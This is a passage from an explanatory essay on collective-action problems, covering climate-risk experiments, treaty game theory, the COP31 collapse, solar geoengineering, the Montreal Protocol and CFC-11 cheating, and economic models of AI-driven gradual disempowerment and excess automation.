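Laboratory experiments can show whether people will pay to avoid a shared disaster when they know what they stand to lose. Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, gave students 40 euros each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every student chose to pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund. If the group raised 120 euros, an average of 20 each, its members kept what they had left. If it fell short, they all lost their remaining money with a probability they knew in advance. This probability varied between groups, with ten groups at each level.

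| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Expected money left if everyone pays 20 euros | Expected money left if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a risk of 10 per cent, the groups were right, financially, not to pay. At 50 per cent, paying and not paying had the same average payoff, and nearly every group failed.

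The result at 90 per cent is more worrying. If the other five members had paid 100 euros between them, the sixth would do much better to pay the last 20 and keep 20 than to keep 40 with only a 10 per cent chance of not losing it, which makes this an assurance game. Half of the groups still failed, even though they had only six members with equal wealth, a known target and an almost certain penalty.

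The experiment is a poor guide to how often countries would fail, since governments can negotiate and have far more than 40 euros at stake. But it suggests that people will pay much less if they think the disaster is unlikely, and that even a clear common interest may not be enough to make them cooperate.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know how much they have to contribute. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost 10 cents each and ten that cost 1 euro each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group fell short of a threshold, each member lost 15 euros. Before contributing, the students could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but the pledges weren't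 binding.

In some groups the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per student. Giving 15 chips cost a student 6 euros, so it was well worth doing if the others had given 135. Most of these groups avoided the loss. They also did well when the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from 10 to 20 euros.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Members of these groups pledged much more than they gave. On average, the groups gave fewer than 100 chips, which made the loss certain.

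The students' incentives explain the difference. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the student who gives it, and the usual payment adds another 5. An expensive chip costs its giver 1 euro and brings them only 20 cents, but it brings the whole group 2 euros. Uncertainty about the threshold has therefore turned an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the group would do best to give all 200 chips but each member would do best to give none of the expensive ones.

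By the same arithmetic, a smaller uncertainty about the threshold would do no harm. If the possible thresholds covered a range of fewer than about 16 chips, an expensive chip would be worth more than 1 euro even to a selfish player, because it would be much more likely to be the one that reaches the threshold.

The actual climate resembles the version with the uncertain threshold. Governments negotiated the limits of 1.5 and 2°C, and scientists don't claim that disaster begins exactly at either. Barrett and Dannenberg think this uncertainty may explain why countries agree on a collective goal and then act as if they did not see the danger.

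### Why climate treaties tend to be small or shallow

A treaty could solve a prisoner's dilemma by punishing countries that don't contribute, but there is no world government to force countries to join or stay. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties would survive if every country were free to leave. For a treaty to survive, no member can gain by leaving and no outsider can gain by joining.

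A simplified version of his argument has 100 identical countries. Each can cut its emissions, which costs it 3.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. Three countries would not sign a treaty to make the cuts, because each would pay 3.5 for a benefit of 3. Four countries would each gain 0.5 from a treaty, and none would leave it, because the other three would then stop cutting too.

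But a fifth member would not stay. Inside the treaty, it would gain 1.5, a benefit of 5 minus a cost of 3.5. If it left, the other four would still find it worthwhile to keep cutting, and it would get a benefit of 4 at no cost. The four could threaten to stop cutting if it left, but the threat would not be believable because carrying it out would hurt them.

The next table compares this example with one in which a cut costs nearly as much as it is worth to the whole world.

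| | A cut costs 3.5 | A cut costs 89.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in the treaty | 4 | 90 |
| World's gain from the treaty | 386 | 945 |
| World's gain if all 100 countries made the cut | 9,650 | 1,050 |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 4% | 90% |

A treaty attracts many members only when cooperation would bring little benefit, and nearly every country prefers to leave the work to others when the benefit would be greatest.

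Negotiators can get more countries to join a treaty by asking less of each, as Barrett showed in *Consensus Treaties* (2002). Suppose the members can credibly inflict a loss of 5 on any country that leaves, for example by restricting trade. A member that pays 3.5 for an emissions cut and gets back 1 would save 2.5 by leaving, which is less than the penalty, so it stays. If the treaty required three such cuts, the member would save 7.5 by leaving, and the penalty would be too small to keep it in.

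The Paris Agreement has this form. Nearly every country joined, but each sets its own pledge, and none faces a penalty for missing it. When the United States left, no rule required the others to respond.

Real countries are less selfish than those in Barrett's model, and some have made expensive emissions cuts without being forced to. They also differ more from one another. A country that depends on oil exports might lose more from a successful treaty than from a warmer climate, and would then have no reason to cooperate unless it were compensated.

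### The collapse at Antalya

Some of these conflicts came into the open at COP31, the United Nations climate summit in the Turkish city of Antalya in November 2026. It ended two days late without an overarching agreement, the first time that had happened since Copenhagen in 2009. Vasilopoulos reports in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* that Russia and 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia opposed any explicit mention of phasing out fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others refused to accept a text without one. The United States did not attend.

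Countries had agreed in Dubai three years earlier to move away from fossil fuels. The failed text, called the Antalya Pact, would have recognised that warming was about to pass 1.5°C and set aims for electrification and carbon capture. The pact now "has no standing", according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Separate talks on cutting emissions also ended without a decision after objections from Saudi Arabia and Russia, according to an Indian think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

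Accounts differ on who was to blame. The Saudi negotiator said Arab countries had caused less than 2 per cent of historical emissions and rich industrial countries should take most of the responsibility. Sources in the Turkish presidency said Saudi Arabia had eventually accepted wording from earlier summits, but the European Union then objected to trade provisions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Summits adopt such texts by consensus, so either side could block the pact.

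The collapse probably did little direct damage to the climate, because the pact contained no penalties and countries can keep their earlier promises without it. Countries also adopted 46 decisions on other matters, including finance, adaptation and carbon markets, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. But if governments cannot agree to mention fossil fuels in a non-binding text, they are far from agreeing to a treaty that would punish countries for burning them.

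### Cheaper solar power and batteries

Treaties are meant to make pollution less attractive, but a cheaper substitute can remove the reason to pollute. In the example of 4 billion people, each gains 100 dollars from the harmful act. If someone invents a harmless alternative that brings 105 dollars, selfish people will switch without a tax, a treaty or any concern for the climate.

This has started to happen with electricity. *Climate Change 2022* (IPCC) reported that the unit costs of solar power and of lithium-ion batteries each fell by about 85 per cent between 2010 and 2019. Batteries help because they store solar power for use after dark. *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (International Renewable Energy Agency, 2025) found that 91 per cent of the large renewable projects completed in 2024 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. Hindustan Times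 reports that Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, says solar power has grown seven times faster than experts expected a decade ago.

The fall in cost was partly a result of policy. Solar panels become roughly 20 per cent cheaper each time the total number ever made doubles, so ten doublings would cut the price by almost 90 per cent. Countries such as Germany and Japan subsidised panels when they were still very expensive, and China later built factories on an enormous scale. The early purchases helped lower the price for everyone who bought later.

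Making clean technology cheaper is a notable exception to Bostrom's view that one actor's decision to be more careful does basically nothing for a Type-2b vulnerability. A country that cuts its own emissions lowers the total only slightly, but if it makes clean technology cheaper, it changes the incentives of every other country, including those that would never sign a treaty.

Cheap solar power has not yet clearly reduced global emissions. A new solar farm may cost less than a new coal plant but more than running an old one that is already paid for. According to The Straits Times, American emissions rose in 2025 by the equivalent of 133 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, far more than any other country's, because of higher electricity demand and a revival of coal power. Cement, long-distance flights and cattle also have no substitute as cheap as solar power, so the original incentive remains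 in these areas.

### Geoengineering and the "free driver"

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The method that scientists discuss most would use high-flying aircraft to spread sulphur particles in the stratosphere. Volcanoes can also put sulphur there, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so.

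Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs in the First 15 Years of Deployment*, estimated that a programme to halve the rate of warming would cost about $2.25 billion a year on average. Dozens of governments could afford that. One country might be able to cool the whole planet by itself, even though no country can stop global warming by cutting only its own emissions.

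The economist Martin Weitzman (2015) analysed these incentives in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities, with Application to Geoengineering*. A free rider leaves others to pay for something that benefits everyone, so the world gets too little of it. The world may get too much of something when a "free driver" can supply it at almost no cost. The country that wants the most cooling sets the amount for everyone, because countries that want less cannot easily remove the particles from the air.

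Suppose five countries want the Earth to be cooler by 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 1.5°C respectively, and each country's loss is the square of the difference between the cooling it wants and the actual cooling.

| Cooling | How it comes about | Total loss of the five countries |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | Nobody acts | 4.18 |
| 0.8°C | The countries vote, and the middle preference wins | 0.98 |
| 1.5°C | The country that wants most cooling acts alone | 3.43 |

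The free driver's choice is only slightly better for the group than doing nothing. It is far worse for the country that wanted 0.2°C, whose loss rises from 0.04 to 1.69. Such a country might blame the free driver for every drought or failed monsoon, whether or not the particles had caused it.

Weitzman proposed that countries vote on the amount of cooling, with any increase requiring more than a simple majority. This would restrain the free driver only if it accepted the result or the other countries could force it to. They would at least be dealing with only a few governments, whose aircraft would be easy to detect. Bostrom warns against developing any form of geoengineering that would let random individuals, who would be much harder to police, drastically alter the climate.

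The free driver has a motive that most governments would understand, such as saving its people from deadly heat, so its incentives fit a Type-2a vulnerability. Too much cooling would probably not devastate civilisation by itself. The greater danger may be stopping suddenly. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so a country has to keep replacing them, while the carbon dioxide remains for centuries. If the particles were offsetting 1°C of warming and a war grounded the aircraft, most of that warming would return within a decade or two, several times faster than the world is warming now.

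## The ozone layer, where the incentives were changed

Countries have largely solved one problem with the same structure as global warming. Hundreds of millions of people used products containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were slowly destroying the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, governments ended nearly all production of CFCs. No world government forced them to, and any of them could have left the treaty.

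### Why nobody had a selfish reason to stop

CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic, so from the 1930s they replaced dangerous refrigerants such as ammonia. Manufacturers later put them in aerosol sprays, air conditioners and foams, and used them to clean electronic circuits.

NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that the gases circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting with anything. When they drift above most of the ozone, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. The chlorine then loses that atom to a stray oxygen atom and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

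The world made about a million tonnes of CFCs a year in the mid-1980s. A spray can with 100 grams of propellant held one ten-billionth of that. Even if a year's production did $100 billion of damage, the can would account for $10 of it, and the buyer, as one of five billion people, would bear about two billionths of a dollar of that.

Many Americans nevertheless stopped buying these sprays in the mid-1970s, after the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the danger but before the United States banned most of the sprays in 1978. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants, which contained no CFCs, were just as cheap. This fits Bostrom's assumption that few people would do the harmful thing if it saved them no money. Households had no such alternative for refrigerators, because nobody made a safe refrigerant.

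Producers had little reason to develop substitutes for CFCs. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but if it had stopped, its competitors could have supplied its customers. DuPont largely gave up its research into substitutes around 1980 because they would have been more expensive and nobody had to buy them.

### A world without the treaty

Several groups have modelled the "world avoided", in which governments never regulated CFCs. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances would keep growing by 3 per cent a year, reaching about twelve times its 1980 level by 2065. Their model combined atmospheric chemistry with winds and temperatures, so ozone loss could change the circulation and cause further loss.

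The simulated world loses 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065, a figure that Live Science's *Climate Success Story* also reports. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then collapses to almost nothing by 2058, because cooling sets off the same reactions there that cause the hole over Antarctica. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn more than double in the northern mid-latitudes, so skin would burn in less than half the time.

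Paul Young and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, also accounted for the effect on plants. Ultraviolet radiation slows plant growth, so plants take less carbon dioxide out of the air. Without the treaty, they estimated, plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. That would leave an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and warm the world by a further 0.5 to 1°C. The ozone-depleting gases would add about 1.7°C through their own greenhouse effect, for a total of roughly 2.5°C.

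The range for carbon is wide because nobody knows how strongly plants would react to so much radiation, which is far beyond what most experiments have tested. According to the all-geo blog post *It's official*, Newman and colleagues' model leaves out how the extra CFCs would warm the sea surface and how more ultraviolet light would affect the chemistry of the lower atmosphere.

Both models also assume that people would have made more CFCs every year while the damage grew. Some governments would surely have acted before two-thirds of the ozone had gone. The models give a good idea of what CFCs could have done, but they don't forecast what would have happened if the Montreal talks had failed.

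### How near this came to devastation

Even the simulated world might not have reached Bostrom's threshold. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the treaty would prevent more than 5 million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. If everyone in the world faced the same risk, the total would be about 100 million deaths over almost two centuries, less than a tenth of the 1.2 billion in the definition. The actual total would be lower because dark skin gives considerable protection.

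The economic threshold is closer. If each degree of warming reduces world GDP by 12 per cent, as Bilal and Känzig estimate, the extra 2.5°C plus the further 1.4°C expected under current policies would cut GDP by about 47 per cent. But as before, this loss is relative to a growing economy, and the calculation applies their result to temperature changes far larger than those they studied.

The biggest unknown is how ozone loss would have affected food. Neither model calculates harvests with only a third of the ozone left, and a severe failure of crops or of the plankton that feeds marine fish could have killed far more people than skin cancer. Unregulated CFCs would have been a disaster, but they would clearly have been a Type-2b vulnerability in Bostrom's sense only if they had caused a large loss of food.

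Slightly different chemistry could have made the danger much greater. The delay in Bostrom's CFC scenario would be especially dangerous because production could keep growing until the warning came. At 3 per cent a year, it would double in about 23 years.

In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen described a more realistic alternative, in which industry developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Atom for atom, he said, bromine is almost 100 times as dangerous to ozone as the chlorine in CFCs. He thought the world would have had a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it. Nobody had chosen chlorine for its effect on ozone, so it was partly luck that governments had time to respond.

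### How the Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs

In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning each spring. According to NASA, the lowest ozone reading fell from 194 Dobson units in 1979 to 124 in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the thinning.

The United States, the most powerful country in the talks, had a selfish reason to act. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Cass Sunstein (2007) reports the EPA's estimates, in 1985 dollars, of what the treaty was worth to the country.

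| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The United States cuts CFCs alone | About $1.4 trillion | $21 billion |
| Other countries cut them too | About $3.6 trillion | $21 billion |

Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, and its size depended on how the EPA valued lives far in the future. But even if the EPA had exaggerated the benefit fiftyfold, acting alone would still have been worth $28 billion to the United States and cost it $21 billion. So the country was not in a prisoner's dilemma, though it had a further $2.2 trillion to gain by persuading others to join.

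A small number of chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, so governments had few factories to control. A treaty also changed those companies' incentives. A rule that applied only to American firms would have led their customers to switch to foreign rivals, whereas limits on all producers would create a market for substitutes that DuPont and other large producers were well placed to supply. DuPont publicly backed international limits in 1986.

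Substitutes were expensive per kilogram, but most products needed very little. If a new refrigerant cost $10 more per kilogram and a refrigerator held 200 grams, the refrigerator would cost $2 more. Some users managed without any substitute. Electronics companies, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to solder them in ways that made cleaning unnecessary.

Poorer countries had less to gain from the treaty and more to lose. They had contributed little to the damage, and many of their people were about to buy their first refrigerator. The treaty gave them ten more years to comply, and in 1990 richer members set up the Multilateral Fund to pay the poorer countries' extra costs. The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did within two years.

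Such payments also have an incentive problem, because each rich country would prefer the others to pay. The sums were, and still are, too small for this to matter much. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, almost half of it left over from earlier years.

The first version of the treaty would not have saved the ozone layer. It required richer countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising. In 1990 members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline forward to 1996. A two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer members can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds everyone. This prevents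 a few countries from blocking progress, as they can at climate summits.

### Why joining became the best choice

The treaty also restricted trade. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members and later stopped selling CFCs to them. They banned imports from non-members of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out to keep using CFCs would find them harder to obtain, and one that hoped to make them for export would lose most of its customers.

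Scott Barrett, whose model of environmental treaties explains why they tend to be small or shallow, examined trade restrictions in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997) and in his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He argues that such restrictions can turn a treaty that every country would rather leave to others into one that every country wants to join, provided enough countries have already joined.

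The example of 100 identical countries from the last section can illustrate his point. A cut costs the country that makes it 3.5 and brings every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. Suppose members and outsiders stop trading with each other, and each country loses 0.05 for every country on the other side. The table shows the result for a country deciding whether to join.

| Other countries already in the treaty | Result if it joins | Result if it stays out | Better choice |
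|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.05 | 9.50 | Stay out |
| 50 | 45.05 | 47.50 | Stay out |
| 75 | 71.30 | 71.25 | Join |
| 99 | 96.50 | 94.05 | Join |

The trade restrictions turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. When the treaty has few members, a country that joins pays to cut its ozone-depleting chemicals and loses most of its trade. Once 75 others have joined, staying out costs a country more in lost trade than it saves by not making the cut.

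Countries could still all stay out of a treaty, each waiting for the others to join. A treaty can prevent this by taking effect only when it has enough members. In the example, a country could safely sign a treaty that required 76 members, because it would not be bound unless 75 others signed too. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled substances. This requirement was easier to meet than it sounds, because the United States, the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union used most of these substances.

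The threat to cut off trade must also be believable, since it hurts those who carry it out. When nearly every country is a member, each member loses little, only 0.05 in the example when a single country stays out. Barrett points out that members may even gain from the restrictions if production would otherwise move abroad, because they would lose jobs and part of their own cuts would be undone. An importer could also tell fairly easily whether a refrigerator contained CFCs, whereas it would be much harder to work out how much coal went into making a car.

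Trade restrictions and better substitutes reinforced each other. In the example, a member that left the treaty would lose 4.95 in trade. When each cut costs 3.5, that loss is enough to hold the country to one cut but not two. If a cheaper substitute lowers the cost of a cut to 2, leaving saves only 1 per cut, and the same loss can hold the country to four. Members could therefore agree to stricter limits as the technology improved, without harsher penalties.

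Every country has now ratified the protocol. It is hard to say how much the trade restrictions contributed, because the payments and cheaper substitutes also encouraged countries to join. Members hardly ever had to use the restrictions, which leaves little evidence of their effect even if the threat of them worked perfectly.

### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

The treaty banned production of CFCs for almost all uses worldwide from 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported, in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, that somebody was probably making CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, again. The concentration of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, but only about half as fast as before 2012. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or about a quarter, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

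The air samples also suggested where the CFC-11 was coming from. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 also contained other industrial gases typical of East Asia.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced the increase mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They combined models of the wind with measurements from stations on islands in South Korea and Japan, which recorded a spike in CFC-11 whenever the wind brought polluted air. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than it had before 2013, at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese companies that admitted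 using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

China inspected foam makers and closed illegal producers. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the increase. Much of the remainder leaks slowly from old foam. A further study found that eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall, with a wide margin of error.

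The other members did not have to punish China. Its government could stop the cheating with little harm to the country, and ignoring it would have been embarrassing once scientists had published its location. The outcome might have been different if the government itself had profited from the cheating, or if the gas had been vital to China's economy.

The response was quick, but detection took about five years. That delay is tolerable for a pollutant that builds up slowly. The extra 13,000 tonnes a year was a little over 1 per cent of what the world produced in the mid-1980s. Detection also depended on monitoring stations being downwind, and scientists never traced all the increase.

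Such detective work may become harder. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery. At Kigali, countries discussed new monitoring stations in regions with few of them, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them. The Ozone Secretariat says they also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade. Observed emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls, still do not match what countries report.

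### Recovery so far

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because the gases already in the air last for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

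The size of the ozone hole in a single year depends more on the weather than on the treaty. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, after one of the smallest in decades in 2025. An unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica, made the 2026 hole so large. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes Newman's estimate that the hole, which reached 10.5 million square miles, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

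A more lasting problem is that the treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators allowed this because they expected factories to use less of them over time and to let only 0.5 per cent escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* that found feedstock use instead rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, with about 3.6 per cent escaping. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be if factories used the same amount as in 2000 and let only 0.5 per cent escape.

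The study projects that this could delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by about seven years, until around 2073. It evidently measures recovery differently from the WMO, which expects ozone outside the polar regions to recover by 2040. The original incentive remains, since a factory that lets a cheap chemical escape loses a little money while others bear nearly all the harm. But members could extend the treaty to cover feedstocks, as they have extended it before.

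Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. So in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries agreed to reduce their use of HFCs, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

### What other cases lack

Fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs. CFCs were a minor ingredient in most of the products that contained them, whereas coal, oil and gas still supply most of the world's energy. The EPA estimated that the United States would gain more than 60 times what it spent on cutting CFCs, even if it acted alone. Few countries would break even if they cut carbon dioxide on their own, and for some of them oil is the main source of income. Trade restrictions strong enough to persuade these countries to cut emissions would also be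 expensive for everyone else, so threats to impose them are less credible.

A treaty against a nuclear first strike could not tolerate as much cheating. The CFC-11 from China amounted to about 1 per cent of former production and did little damage, but 1 per cent of the nuclear weapons that existed in 1986 would have been 700 warheads. Other states also could not wait five years to discover a violation and then persuade the offender to stop.

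The race to build superintelligent AI resembles the ozone case in one respect, because a handful of companies lead it and they depend on a few makers of advanced chips, whose trade governments could restrict. But the leading states expect to gain from continuing the race, whereas the United States expected to gain from giving up CFCs. Air samples can reveal a hidden CFC factory from hundreds of miles away, but no comparable test exists for a dangerous algorithm. Developers also have no obvious substitute to sell, because a safer but less capable system would not give its owner the lead they are competing for.

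## Many small decisions to replace people with AI

When a company replaces a clerk with AI, it saves a salary and changes little else. If millions of employers, officials and customers make similar choices, people may lose most of their influence over the institutions they live under. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI suddenly seizing power, and that the loss could become permanent. Nobody has to want that result, so the incentives are those of a Type-2b vulnerability, as with global warming.

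### Why institutions serve people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies and governments mostly give people what they want for two reasons. The first is that people control them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions depend on people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

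People's economic bargaining power comes from what others would lose if they stopped cooperating. Suppose a worker's output is worth $100 a day to an employer. If nobody else could do the job, the worker could demand almost $100. Once an AI can do the same work for $30, the employer has little reason to pay the worker much more than $30, even if it never buys the AI.

An employer that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving but imposes an externality on other people. Demand for human work and tax revenue from wages both fall slightly, and one fewer person can go on strike or refuse an order. Each effect is tiny, like the warming from one household's emissions, and the employer feels almost none of it.

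### The economy, culture and the state

Companies compete to please ordinary people largely because they have wages to spend. If AI does most of the work, more income will go to whoever owns the machines, and companies may produce more for one another and for governments than for households. Total output is a poor guide to whether this is happening. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays out 60 in wages. If AI triples output to 300 but wages shrink to a tenth of the total, workers get 30, half as much as before.

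Culture has depended on people to write songs, stories and political slogans and to decide which ones to pass on. AI can produce these faster and more cheaply, and can tailor them to each person. It can also act as a companion or adviser. A company that earns money from attention will tend to offer whatever keeps people watching, and what they watch partly shapes their tastes. Customers could therefore choose freely and still come to want things that harm them.

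Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. When hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed, but an automated force might not refuse such an order.

Kulveit and colleagues also draw a comparison with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and so have less need to tax their citizens. Suppose a health programme costs a government 10 and raises what people produce by 50. At a tax rate of 30 per cent it brings in 15, so even a government that cared only about revenue would pay for it. If AI did most of the work and the programme raised output by only 20, it would bring in 6, and such a government would cancel it. Voters could still insist on the programme, but their votes would be their only leverage. That may be enough where institutions are strong. Norway,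 for example, was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one.

Pressure to replace people in one area can spread to the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying, and a government that depends on their taxes will hesitate to restrain them. A government that fears a rival state may automate its ministries and army to keep up. If AI also supplies most of the news and advice, voters may come to see these changes as natural or even desirable. People usually rely on one institution to correct another, as when a government regulates an industry, but this may fail if both stop depending on people around the same time.

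The same links could also work in people's favour, because voters who still have power could use the state to spread the income from AI. The argument for a downward spiral explains how each link might work but doesn't measure how strong it is.

### A model in which firms automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model one part of the process in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays people off reduces revenue for every firm in its market.

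In the model, several identical firms decide at the same time what share of their jobs to automate, and all can foresee how layoffs will affect demand. Each job produces one unit of goods, whether a person or an AI does it. Firms automate the easiest jobs first, and each further job costs more to automate. Laid-off workers replace part of their lost income. Workers spend a fixed share of their income on the firms' goods, while owners spend nothing on them. All goods sell at one price, so the firms share any loss of demand equally.

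Suppose there are seven firms, a worker costs $100, and AI can do the same job for $30. Laid-off workers recover 30 per cent of their lost wages, and workers spend half their income on the firms' goods. Automating a job saves the firm $70, but it also reduces workers' income by $70 and their spending by $35. The firm that cut the job loses only $5 of that spending, and its six rivals lose the other $30.

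Suppose also that the cost of fitting AI into a firm rises steadily, from nothing for the first job to $100 for the last. A firm acting alone automates 65 per cent of its jobs, stopping when this cost reaches $65, which is its $70 saving minus its $5 share of the lost revenue. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 of lost revenue and stop at 35 per cent. The table shows the change in one firm's profit per original job, compared with no automation at any firm.

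| Share this firm automates | Share the other six automate | Change in this firm's profit per job |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | +$6.13 |
| 65% | 35% | +$10.63 |
| 35% | 65% | −$2.88 |
| 65% | 65% | +$1.63 |

Each firm does better by automating 65 per cent of its jobs whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. All seven end up with $1.63 instead of $6.13. Workers lose more, as their average income per original job falls from $75.50 to $54.50. If one firm held back while the rest went ahead, it would give up $4.50 per job and its rivals would gain $9 between them.

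More competition makes the problem worse. A single firm would bear the whole loss of demand, so it would stop automating at 35 per cent, whereas 100 firms would each automate almost 70 per cent.

Firms can even lose money overall by automating. If AI did the job for $60, workers spent all their income on the firms' goods, and switching to AI cost nothing, each automated job would save $40 and destroy $70 of demand. But the firm that automated the job would bear only $10 of that loss, so all seven firms would automate every job. Each would end up $30 per job worse off than if none had automated.

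### What would change the firms' choice

Many popular remedies would not affect how many jobs each firm cuts. A universal basic income adds the same amount to demand whether or not a firm automates. A tax on profits takes the same share of every possible profit, so the most profitable choice stays the same. A voluntary agreement would help only partly unless every firm joined. If four of the seven firms decided together, they would take into account $20 of the lost demand and automate half their jobs, but each of them could still gain by breaking the agreement.

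Retraining helps more, because laid-off workers who find good jobs keep spending. To remove the excess automation completely, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a Pigouvian tax on each automated job, equal to the revenue other firms lose when that job disappears. In the example, the tax is $30 and would lead each firm to stop automating at 35 per cent.

The tax would raise $10.50 per original job. If the government returned this money to the firms equally, each would get the full $6.13 gain. If it kept the money, each firm would be $4.38 worse off than before anyone automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather use the revenue to help displaced workers, but money spent that way could not also go back to the firms. Firms might therefore oppose the tax even though it corrects a mistake they all regret. A tax in one country could also push automation abroad.

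The result depends heavily on what laid-off workers earn afterward. If they moved into better-paid jobs, each layoff would add to demand, and firms would automate too little because their rivals would get most of the benefit. Past waves of technology eventually created better jobs, but studies of displaced workers have found large, lasting earnings losses.

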